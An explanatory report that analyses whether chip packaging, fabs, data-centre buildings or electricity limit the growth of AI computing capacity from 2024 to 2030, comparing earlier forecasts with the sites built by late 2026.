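# Power, data centres or chips: which shortage limits the growth of AI computing, 2024 to 2030

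## What a binding constraint is and how AI computing capacity is measured

AI systems run on specialised processors, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Developers need them to train a model and then to run it for users, which is called inference. AI computing capacity is the stock of these processors that is installed, powered and working. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 this capacity drew tens of gigawatts (billions of watts) worldwide, about as much as New York state uses at its peak.

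Adding AI computing capacity requires working chips, a finished building and electricity in the same place at the same time. A company that lacks one of these gets no new computing from having more of the others. The missing input is called the binding constraint, because its shortage limits total output at that time. The binding constraint has changed from one input to another since 2023, and analysts disagree about which will limit output through 2030. To settle the dispute, they need a common unit for chips, buildings and power, and a way to identify a shortage from outside the companies.

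### From wafer to running server

A fab (a chip factory) makes many processors at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. The newest AI processors need a leading-edge node, one of the most advanced chipmaking processes in volume production. In 2026 the main leading-edge nodes are the N3 (3-nanometre) and N2 (2-nanometre) families of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. AI processors use N3. The fab prints the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These tools go in a cleanroom, a dust-free space that must be built before they can be installed.

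The processor die, or bare chip, also needs fast memory beside it. Memory makers produce memory chips on separate wafers and stack them into high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. TSMC then joins the die and HBM into one unit in a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and is packaged about 8 weeks before. A processor that ships at the end of December therefore used fab capacity in early September.

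In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on chips and data centres, estimated how many wafers Nvidia's Rubin chips require. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, planned to release Rubin late that year. One gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from an older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers. Each N3 wafer therefore supports about 18 kilowatts of running equipment and requires about three memory wafers.

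Once packaged, the chip goes into a server, where supporting equipment adds to the power needed to run it. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) calculates the total for the H100, an earlier Nvidia processor. The chip is rated at 700 watts. Its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and network parts adds about 575 watts, and storage, management servers and switches elsewhere in the cluster bring the total to 1,389 watts per chip. A cluster of 20,480 such chips needs 28.4 megawatts of critical IT power, the electricity drawn by the servers and the equipment racked with them, excluding cooling and conversion losses.

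The racks stand in data halls. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimated that one Microsoft building holds 48 megawatts of critical IT power in five halls. Power typically reaches a large campus at more than 100,000 volts. A substation on the site steps it down to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts, and a second transformer near the hall brings it to 415 volts. The current then passes through a battery-backed supply, which covers the minute or so that a backup generator takes to start. A powered shell is a building with all of this installed and energised, ready for servers. In a "warm shell", the utility connection is ready, but the tenant still has to install the electrical and cooling equipment before the building can take chips.

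### Critical IT power, facility power and generating capacity

Companies quote capacity in gigawatts without always stating whether they mean the power drawn by the processors, the servers, all IT equipment or the whole facility. Facility power is all the electricity a data centre draws, which is critical IT power plus cooling and losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by critical IT power. For Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load, Epoch AI estimates that the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their processors, all IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. On these estimates, the facility draws about 2.44 times as much power as the processors, which therefore account for about 41% of the power entering the site.

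*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) gives a much lower PUE of 1.145 for AI sites. That figure is a simulated yearly average, while Epoch's 1.4 is a ratio at peak operation, averaged from two industry estimates. The yearly average is suitable for calculating a year's electricity use, but the peak figure is the right one for sizing a connection, because the connection has to cover the worst hour. Patel's rule of thumb, 20 to 30% on top of critical IT power, falls between the two.

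Converting facility power into the power plant capacity needed to supply it takes another step. Plants break down and the sun sets, so a grid operator credits each plant with only part of its nameplate capacity, the most it can produce. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* credit a combined-cycle gas plant with 78% of nameplate, a simpler gas turbine with 67% and solar panels that follow the sun with 10%. For the same delivery year, PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) set a requirement of 156,013 megawatts of accredited capacity against a forecast peak load of 165,954 megawatts, or 0.94 megawatts for each megawatt of load. The requirement includes a reserve but is still below the load because it counts plants after the discount. The reserve,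 which *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts at roughly 20%, applies to nameplate capacity.

For one gigawatt of critical IT power the conversion runs as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT power | | 1.00 GW |
| Facility power at peak | × 1.4 | 1.40 GW |
| Accredited generating capacity | × 0.94 | 1.32 GW |
| Nameplate capacity, combined-cycle gas | ÷ 0.78 | 1.69 GW |

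With simpler gas turbines the last figure would be 1.96 gigawatts, and with solar panels alone about 13.

A site off the grid offers a rough check. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) describes an OpenAI campus in Texas with 1.4 gigawatts of critical IT power and more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. The engines supply behind-the-meter power, which is generated at the data centre for its own use and does not pass through the public grid. They total at least 2.1 gigawatts, or 1.5 gigawatts for each gigawatt of IT load, which is a little below the grid figure.

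Another weakness of the gigawatt as a unit is that it measures electricity, and newer chips perform more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, so a gigawatt of new chips performs about twice as much computation as a gigawatt of chips from two years earlier. The gigawatt is still the best common measure for chips, buildings and power.

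### Capacity as the smallest of three numbers

Let *C* stand for the chips available in a year, *S* for the powered shells ready to take them and *P* for the electricity that generators and lines can deliver to those shells at full load, all in gigawatts of critical IT power. The capacity that companies can switch on in that year is

*A* = min(*C*, *S*, *P*).

Each term is itself the minimum of several inputs. A chip needs a processor die, HBM and a packaging slot, so the scarcest of the three sets *C*. *S* and *P* also overlap somewhat, because a finished building does not count as a powered shell until the utility connects it. A delayed grid connection therefore lowers *S* just as a construction delay does.

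This example uses an invented industry that starts from nothing. The industry keeps whatever it does not use in one year for the next, shown here as "left over".

| Gigawatts of critical IT power | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: new + left over | 4 + 0 = 4 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Powered shells: new + left over | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 12 + 0 = 12 |
| Electricity: new + left over | 7 + 0 = 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
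| **Switched on that year** | **4** | **7** | **10** |
| Gain that year from 1 GW more chips | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain that year from 1 GW more shells | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain that year from 1 GW more electricity | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Chips are the binding constraint in the first year, data centre shells in the second, and electricity in the third. Adding more of the scarce input increases capacity only until another input runs short. In the first year, two extra gigawatts of chips would add two gigawatts of capacity, but a third gigawatt would add nothing because the shells would then be full.

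The effect of adding an input also depends on timing. An extra gigawatt of chips in the first year raises the running total at the end of that year from 4 to 5 gigawatts. The total at the end of the second year stays at 11, because the supply of shells limits it by then, so the extra chips only bring one gigawatt forward by a year. An extra gigawatt of electricity in the first year leaves the total unchanged for two years, then adds a gigawatt in the third. A company that can foresee the later shortage therefore has good reason to pay for an input that does not yet add capacity.

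Adding the missing input may also earn far more than it costs. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid gigawatt of IT load costs about $5 billion, and Patel puts the rent on a gigawatt of AI computing at roughly $10 billion a year. If the chips and the building are already standing idle, the plant brings in its cost in about six months, but it brings in nothing if chips are what's missing.

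National and global totals can overstate usable computing capacity, because one company may hold the chips while another holds the powered shells. Suppose one company has 3 gigawatts of chips and 1 gigawatt of powered shells, and another has 1 gigawatt of chips and 3 gigawatts of shells. Together they own 4 gigawatts of each, but unless they trade they can switch on only 2 gigawatts, because the first company is short of shells and the second is short of chips.

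### Why lead times matter

Lead time is the time from ordering or starting something to having it in use. For the inputs of AI computing it usually exceeds a year, so each year's supply depends mostly on what people ordered long before. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) notes that the large data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. Capital spending, which is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, runs ahead of capacity for the same reason. Patel expected Google to spend $180 billion in 2026, a large part of it on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029 and on buildings for 2027. Dividing a year's spending by the price of a gigawatt therefore gives a poor estimate of that year's new capacity.

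When demand jumps, the input with the least slack limits supply at first, and the input that is slowest to expand can limit it later. Suppose demand for AI chips doubles overnight. Packaging lines have 10% spare capacity and take one year to expand, while fabs have 50% and take three years. In the first year, packaging is the bottleneck and limits output to 1.1 times the old level. Once the new packaging lines are running, output rises to 1.5 times the old level, where the fabs limit it for two more years.

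Slack includes capacity that other customers use today but would give up for a price, as well as idle machines. According to Patel, AI chips could for some years take over fab and memory capacity that had served phones and personal computers, while packaging, power and data centres had to grow almost from scratch. Fabs take longer to build than any of these, but using existing capacity delayed the point at which their construction time limited growth.

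### Yearly additions and the installed total

The minimum model describes how much computing capacity companies switch on in a year. The installed total is all the capacity they have switched on so far, minus what they have retired. News reports often mix the two.

Epoch AI estimated total AI computing capacity at about 30 gigawatts of facility power worldwide. It counted the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold up to the end of 2025 and multiplied each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for everything around it. The total therefore includes any chips that had been sold but were still waiting for a data centre.

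Patel expected the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts of critical IT power in 2026, or 24 to 26 gigawatts of facility power with his allowance for losses. That is nearly as much as Epoch's total for the whole world, although the comparison is rough because Epoch counted only AI chips and Patel's figure does not separate them from other servers. Total capacity can still grow fast during a severe shortage. If a bottleneck held additions at 20 gigawatts a year, a stock of 30 gigawatts would grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third.

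Server retirements matter more as the stock of servers ages. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years. When they cut this to four and left shipments unchanged, their estimate of total US data centre electricity use in 2030 fell from 649 to 590 terawatt-hours.

The same study converts the 649 terawatt-hours into 148 gigawatts of interconnection capacity, an increase of 17.4 gigawatts a year from 2024. Interconnection is the process by which a grid operator studies, approves and builds a connection for a new load or power plant, and interconnection capacity is the most power that a site asks to draw. The study estimates that data centres use only about half of this capacity on average, because they build in so much redundancy. Using 649 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing 74 gigawatts on average, which therefore corresponds to 148 gigawatts of interconnection capacity.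 The 17.4 gigawatts measures growth in that capacity, so it is not directly comparable with Patel's 20 gigawatts of servers, although the two figures are similar.

### How to tell which input is short

Outsiders rarely see *C*, *S* and *P* directly. They work from signs, and every one of them can mislead.

Idle chips are the most direct evidence that buildings or power are short, but chips also stand idle for other reasons. Patel estimated that about 15% of newly deployed Blackwell processors, the Nvidia generation before Rubin, have to be removed, some only to be reseated and others to be returned to the manufacturer, and that some cloud companies need six months to get their chips running. Rising inventory in a chip designer's accounts is weaker evidence. Epoch AI treats this inventory as a mixture of raw materials such as HBM, half-finished processors and finished goods, and the first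 two grow whenever production does. Lightly used servers are not spare capacity either. Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers will average 20% utilisation in 2030 because operators size them for the busiest hours.

A powered building with no servers in it suggests a shortage of chips, unless the building cannot support the servers. Patel and colleagues found that in 2024 most data centres that rent out space could supply about 12 kilowatts to a rack, barely more than one H100 server draws. A GB200 rack draws up to 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Meta demolished a partly constructed building because its design could not handle such high power densities. A full building can also hide a shortage of a particular kind of chip. According to Patel, Google could not get enough of its own processors, called TPUs, to fill its data centres, so it installed many Nvidia chips instead.

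Rental prices are easier to observe. Patel put the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, and knew of AI developers who had signed two- to three-year contracts at as much as $2.40 an hour for chips that were already two years old. Rents like these show that operating capacity is scarce, but not which input is missing, because a shortage of chips, data centre shells or electricity would raise them in the same way.

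The prices of the inputs themselves show more specifically which one is short, provided that sellers let them move. In early 2026 memory makers were raising their prices steeply, but TSMC was not, although its N3 capacity was also short according to Patel. TSMC rationed its wafers by choosing which customers got them. A regulated cap can also stop a price from reflecting a shortage. In July 2026 PJM (2026) announced the result of its auction for electricity generating capacity for 2028/2029. The price fell by 2.5%, to $325 per megawatt-day, even though supply was 6,831 megawatts short of the reliability requirement, compared with roughly 6,500 in the previous auction. The price fell because it was at the cap, which had come down slightly. Without the cap, it would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.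 PJM said the shortfall arose because demand is growing faster than supply. Even if PJM had bought every megawatt on offer, it would have remained more than 5,500 megawatts short.

Order backlogs, by contrast, overstate demand, because developers who need one grid connection may request it from several utilities. Pandey and colleagues reported that by mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio held requests for 35 gigawatts, 68% of them from applicants who did not control the land. Binding orders are a better measure. Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders for behind-the-meter equipment serving AI, excluding hundreds of gigawatts of announcements they considered baseless. But some binding orders are for projects that later fail, and a second-hand market has begun to form for their turbines.

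The remaining evidence is what companies say, either directly or through others, and it needs care. To take an example from Ontiveros and colleagues' study of the grid, a utility may promise a developer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029, often with no penalty. Executives mostly know their own company's shortage, which may differ from their competitor's, and suppliers have an interest in how scarce their product appears. The Berkeley study describes the AI chip market as "constrained by die supply", but it bases this on conversations with an analyst at IDC, a market-research firm, rather than on its own measurements. SemiAnalysis publishes some of the most detailed estimates in this field, but it sells the data behind them, and when Patel was asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027, he told the questioner to buy his data.

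## 2023 to early 2025: chip packaging runs short and forecasters expect power to be next

In the summer of 2023, Nvidia could not make enough H100 processors to meet demand. Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX server business, attributed the shortage to packaging rather than TSMC's wafer production, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, agreed in September, telling Nikkei, "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity" (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). TSMC sells both wafers and packaging, so Liu had little to gain by naming the wrong one. TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs, and Liu expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half. In August, JPMorgan analysts had estimated a similar shortfall of 20 to 30%, according to TrendForce (2023).

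### Why packaging ran short first

CoWoS places the processor die and its HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that joins them with short, dense connections. Conventional packaging cannot make connections that dense, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. Almost nothing except AI processors needs them, so TSMC had built only enough capacity for a small market. In 2023 that was about 8,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*. This figure counts wafers going through the packaging line, each holding several finished units, so it is not comparable with a fab's output. When demand jumped, AI chip designers could take over fab capacity from other customers, but there was hardly any packaging capacity to take over.

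Companies such as ASE and Amkor, which package chips for others, offered similar processes but expanded slowly. When a package with four processor dies and eight HBM stacks fails, the packager loses parts worth hundreds or thousands of dollars, rather than the single chip lost in an ordinary package. Shilov reports that analysts thought the margins were too thin to justify this risk. That left most of the expansion to TSMC, which needed complex equipment from many vendors and newly trained staff for each new line.

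TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI assembled year-end figures from analysts and the trade press:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (estimate) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4 times |

Interpolating linearly between these year-end figures gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025, 107% more than in 2024. *Worldwide Semiconductor Advanced Packaging Market Forecast and Analysis, 2025–2029* gives 680,000 wafers and 106% growth. The two growth rates are close, though the series may share some sources.

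TSMC expanded its packaging capacity much faster than it first planned. According to Tom's Hardware, an early plan called for 14,500 to 16,600 wafers a month by the end of 2024, a level TSMC had roughly reached a year sooner. In August 2023 JPMorgan expected 28,000 to 30,000 by the end of 2024. Later that year TSMC raised its target by a fifth to 35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand*. TSMC met or slightly beat that figure, which was more than double its early plan. This suggests that packaging capacity took about a year to add once TSMC had decided to spend the money.

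Even so, the shortage lasted about as long as Liu had predicted. If TSMC was meeting 80% of demand in September 2023, a quarter more capacity would have closed the gap. TSMC added more than that within months, but demand kept growing. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) were still taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. The pressure eased only as capacity grew through 2025. By March 2025, when Liu's year and a half ended, TSMC was packaging roughly 45,000 wafers a month, more than five times as many as in the summer of 2023.

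The shortage of packaging held back chips worth far more than the packaging itself. Packaging made up 19% of what the four designers spent on chip components in early 2024 and 15% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

### The fabs still had room

In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic production (wafers from the 3-to-5-nanometre processes that make processor dies). Epoch AI calculated each share by dividing the estimated amount the chips used by the estimated amount suppliers produced.

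To estimate consumption, Epoch divided each company's chip revenue by average selling prices to get the number of chips sold. It added the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, because even unfinished processors have already used wafers. It then converted chips into components using die size, the number of dies per wafer, the fraction that work and the amount of HBM in each package. To estimate supply, it divided TSMC's revenue from the relevant processes by the price of a wafer and adjusted for TSMC's market share of roughly 90%, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For CoWoS it used the capacity series above, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, and for HBM it used the value of the market, about $31.6 billion. Each supply figure covers the months when that input was being used for chips sold in 2025.

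Few of these quantities are public, so Epoch gave each uncertain one a range and ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The logic share changed little in a later version of the method, which shortened the lag between finishing a die and shipping the product from 16 weeks to 10 and put the share at about 11%. Epoch's quarterly counts of 3-nanometre wafers for 2025 are also within 4 to 13% of SemiAnalysis's.

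To double their output in 2025, the four designers would have needed about 400,000 more logic wafers, or about 14% of what everyone else was using. They could have outbid other customers for those wafers. But they already had over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity, so buying all the rest would have let them make only about 11% more chips.

Epoch AI describes advanced logic as "still heavily utilized" but calls it a softer constraint, because AI chip designers could take a larger share of existing capacity without waiting for a new fab. That spare capacity was limited to the processes AI chips used at the time, mostly TSMC's 5-nanometre family. It had run out by early 2026, as designers moved to N3.

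The evidence of shortages is Liu's 80% figure for packaging and, for memory, the fact that suppliers had sold out. AI designers' high shares of packaging and HBM explain why the shortages were hard to relieve, but do not prove that they existed. AI designers would buy nearly all the HBM even if it were plentiful, because hardly anyone else has a use for it. Their share of HBM also jumped in early 2025 partly because new US export controls shut out Chinese buyers, to whom Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone.

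### Forecasters turn to electricity

With packaging capacity doubling every year, forecasters began to ask what would stop growth next. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that it would be power. Epoch AI's more detailed analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), reached the same conclusion. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues extrapolated the growth of the largest machines to June 2030 and also concluded that power would be the next limit. *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the research institute of the US electric power industry, estimated how much electricity AI training would need but did not model whether anyone could supply it.

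These forecasts can now be checked against real sites. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which it runs for Anthropic, with 1,037 megawatts of critical IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The largest one under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch estimates these figures from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images or, where it knows the chips, from their number and type. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be between 740 and 1,450 megawatts.

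Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster than power. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same peak computing speed, and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 100,000 at xAI's first Colossus in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The record shows what the best-placed company managed to power, but not how many others were waiting for a connection.

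| Power of the largest cluster, site or training run | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, training cluster | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW |
| Epoch AI in 2024, training run | | | 6 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, supercomputer | 0.6 GW | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| EPRI, training run | | 1–2 GW | 4–16 GW |
| Epoch AI in November 2026, actual or planned site | 1.04 GW | 2.26 GW | |

The last row counts critical IT power. Facility power, which is closer to what the forecasts describe, would be 20 to 40% higher.

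### How Epoch AI's 2024 report put power below chips

The computation used to train the largest AI models had been growing about fourfold a year. By mid-2024, the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a processor performs. Six more years of growth at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In its report, Epoch AI asked whether the world could supply enough electricity and chips for one such run by 2030.

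To find the electricity needed, Epoch scaled up a known case. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other overheads. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected hardware to become four times as efficient and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double that. It also expected runs to last three times as long, which spreads the same work over more days and so lowers the power needed at any moment. Together these cut the requirement by a factor of 24:

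27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW.

The same run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents.

To estimate the electricity available, Epoch started with US data-centre capacity of about 40 gigawatts and assumed it would grow by 15% a year, in line with forecasts from utilities and analysts, to about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Ordinary cloud and internet services would use 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, or 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainty in each step, Epoch gave a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts. A supply this large would come from many sites, and Epoch checked that a run could be split among them. Two round trips of an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop would take only 110 milliseconds, and companies could afford enough cable to carry the data. Epoch thought a single campus could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts.

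Chip supply depended on the two inputs that were short in 2024, CoWoS and HBM. Epoch expected AI processor production to grow by 30 to 100% a year, as those inputs had. It did not expect wafers to limit this growth, because Nvidia's forecast output of 2 million H100s for 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. After dividing the accumulated stock among competing companies and setting some aside for inference, Epoch estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for the largest training run.

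| For one training run in 2030 | Electricity | Chips (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to stay on trend | 6 GW | almost 20 million |
| Available, central estimate | 8 GW | 100 million |
| Available, range | 2–45 GW | 20–400 million |
| Largest run the range allows | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

On the central estimates, there would be about five times as many chips as the run needed but only a third more electricity, so power set the lower limit. The ranges overlap heavily, so this ranking was a best guess. Epoch also estimated that the supply of training data would allow 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and that delays in passing signals between chips would stop growth only at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

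The ranking depended on a cautious assumption about electricity. Epoch let chip production grow as fast as packaging capacity had, but limited data-centre power to what utilities were already forecasting. It also gave reasons to expect more power. A gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that a kilowatt would run cost about $17,000, so AI companies could easily afford to build their own plants. The United States had added a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. The obstacle was time: a transmission line took about ten years, a new power plant waited an average of five years to be connected, and a transformer could take up to two years. Epoch wrote that power "may be more malleable" than chip supply because the energy industry is less concentrated.

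The chip assumptions have largely held. TSMC had announced that its packaging capacity would grow 60% a year through 2026. Growth at that rate from the end of 2024 would bring capacity to about 96,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to the middle of the current estimate for that date. Wafer output has grown faster than the 5 to 20% a year that Epoch AI assumed for leading-edge processes. The quarterly figures in its later dataset add up to about 2.5 million advanced wafers worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of 53%. Part of that rise may reflect fuller use of existing fabs or higher prices per wafer, which would show up as extra volume under this method.

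The central assumption for 2030, 30 gigawatts of electricity for AI in the United States, was much too low. Perhaps half of the 30 gigawatts that Epoch counted worldwide at the end of 2025 was American, and Patel expected the country to add 24 to 26 gigawatts of facility power for all kinds of servers in 2026. If AI takes even two-thirds of that, the United States will pass the 2030 figure about four years early. Companies found more power than the utilities' forecasts had allowed for, so the calculation that ranked power below chips would give a different result with the supply that has since appeared.

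The fourfold growth in training compute held at least until early 2025. EPRI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times as much as GPT-4 two years before. The size of data centres does not show whether this growth has continued, because a large site may mostly run inference or train smaller models. It does, however, show that the hardware for a training run on that trend could exist by 2030. Epoch AI projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. Reaching 20 million from there would take 17 months at the recent rate of doubling, or 22 months if each doubling took nine months.

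### Aschenbrenner's hundred-gigawatt cluster

Aschenbrenner started from almost the same trend but projected a cluster that needs about 17 times as much power. He assumed training compute would grow tenfold every two years, slightly slower than Epoch did. But he kept power at one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, because he thought chips were already highly specialised and had little efficiency left to gain, and he did not assume that runs would get longer. His cluster's power therefore grows a thousandfold over six years, while the power for Epoch's run grows about two-hundredfold. This faster growth and his higher starting point, 100 megawatts instead of 27, account for the whole gap.

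A 100-gigawatt cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, a fifth of US electricity production. That production had grown by barely 5% in the previous decade. Aschenbrenner thought power was already the main limit on clusters of one to ten gigawatts, because there was little spare capacity, long contracts had tied up most of it, and a new nuclear plant would take a decade to build.

Yet he called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made", and blamed climate commitments, permitting and utility regulation rather than physical limits. The gas field under Pennsylvania and its neighbours already produced enough to generate nearly 150 gigawatts. Fuelling the cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, which forty rigs could finish in ten months if each drilled three a month. Turbines would be harder, and would cost about $100 billion, but a combined-cycle plant takes about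 two years to build.

He considered chips the smaller problem because AI used less than 10% of TSMC's leading-edge output, although he named CoWoS and HBM as the main near-term limits. His own projections make that view hard to defend for 2030, when AI would need four times TSMC's entire leading-edge capacity in 2024 and as much electricity as the whole United States produced at the time. On that path both chips and power would run short, and which ran short first would depend on whether a country could build power plants faster than TSMC could build fabs.

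Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was close. He expected a cluster with about a million H100-equivalents and one gigawatt of power. New Carlisle has the power, and Abilene was due to reach a million H100-equivalents in November. His chip forecast has also held so far. He expected AI's needs to rise from 5–10% of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output to 25% of it in 2026. The four designers used about 400,000 wafers for their 2025 chips, equal to about 16% of the world's 2024 output.

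His figure for 2028 looks far too high. The largest planned sites would have just over a third of the ten million H100-equivalents and less than a quarter of the ten gigawatts. The gap in power is wider because efficiency improved. The first Colossus needed 1.5 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, Abilene needs about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power, and Hyperion should need less than half a kilowatt.

### The 2025 forecasts

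Pilz and colleagues studied machines instead of training runs. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Each year, performance had grown 2.5-fold, half of it from adding chips and half from using better ones, while hardware cost had grown 1.9-fold and power needs had doubled. They applied these rates to Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, which had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts. At those rates, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

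Pilz and colleagues then asked whether a shortage of chips, money or power could stop it. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of world production in 2030, and OpenAI had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on its Stargate project over four years. But 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no campus above one gigawatt had yet been publicly reported. Pilz and colleagues thought 2 gigawatts in 2028 was likely feasible, but expected permits, equipment and local opposition to obstruct anything near 9. They therefore expected companies to spread training over several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, John Ketchum, who heads the utility NextEra, had similarly said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work".

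The largest sites have since grown somewhat faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. Their extrapolation was 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026, but Prometheus already had 760,000 in May. New Carlisle passed one gigawatt at least seven months before the projected date of June 2027. Plans for 2028 are close to the projection, with 2.3 gigawatts at Fairwater compared with the projected 2. Their cost estimate may also have been about right. Hardware costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so a 9-gigawatt site would need $170 to $270 billion of hardware, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling and other overheads.

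The sources list no site of 9 gigawatts, but one could still be built by 2030, because Epoch tracks only projects already under construction and these go up quickly. Colossus 2 went from no working chips in September 2025 to 946 megawatts of capacity 14 months later. Growth may pause first. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch expects the record size to return to its trend only in late 2027 or early 2028, when two very large sites are due to open.

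EPRI and Epoch returned to training runs and wrote the relation between computation and power as a formula:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency).

With past rates, this gives 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year. For future years, the paper assumed that runs would lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year. Many runs already took about 100 days, and a company that trains for more than 14 or 15 months will lose to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. When runs lengthen more slowly, clusters must grow faster to keep computation growing at the same rate, so the forecast rose to between 2.2 and 2.9-fold a year. The high end, 16 gigawatts in 2030, depends on companies paying for those larger clusters. They might accept slower growth in computation instead, and the paper acknowledges that its formula cannot predict which they would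 choose.

By late 2026 at least one site was big enough for the gigawatt training run that EPRI and Epoch had expected by 2028, although there is no evidence that a single run has used the whole site. Individual projects were also roughly on schedule. The paper cited a plan for 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene by 2026. In November the site had 824 megawatts of IT power, which implies facility power of 1.0 to 1.15 gigawatts.

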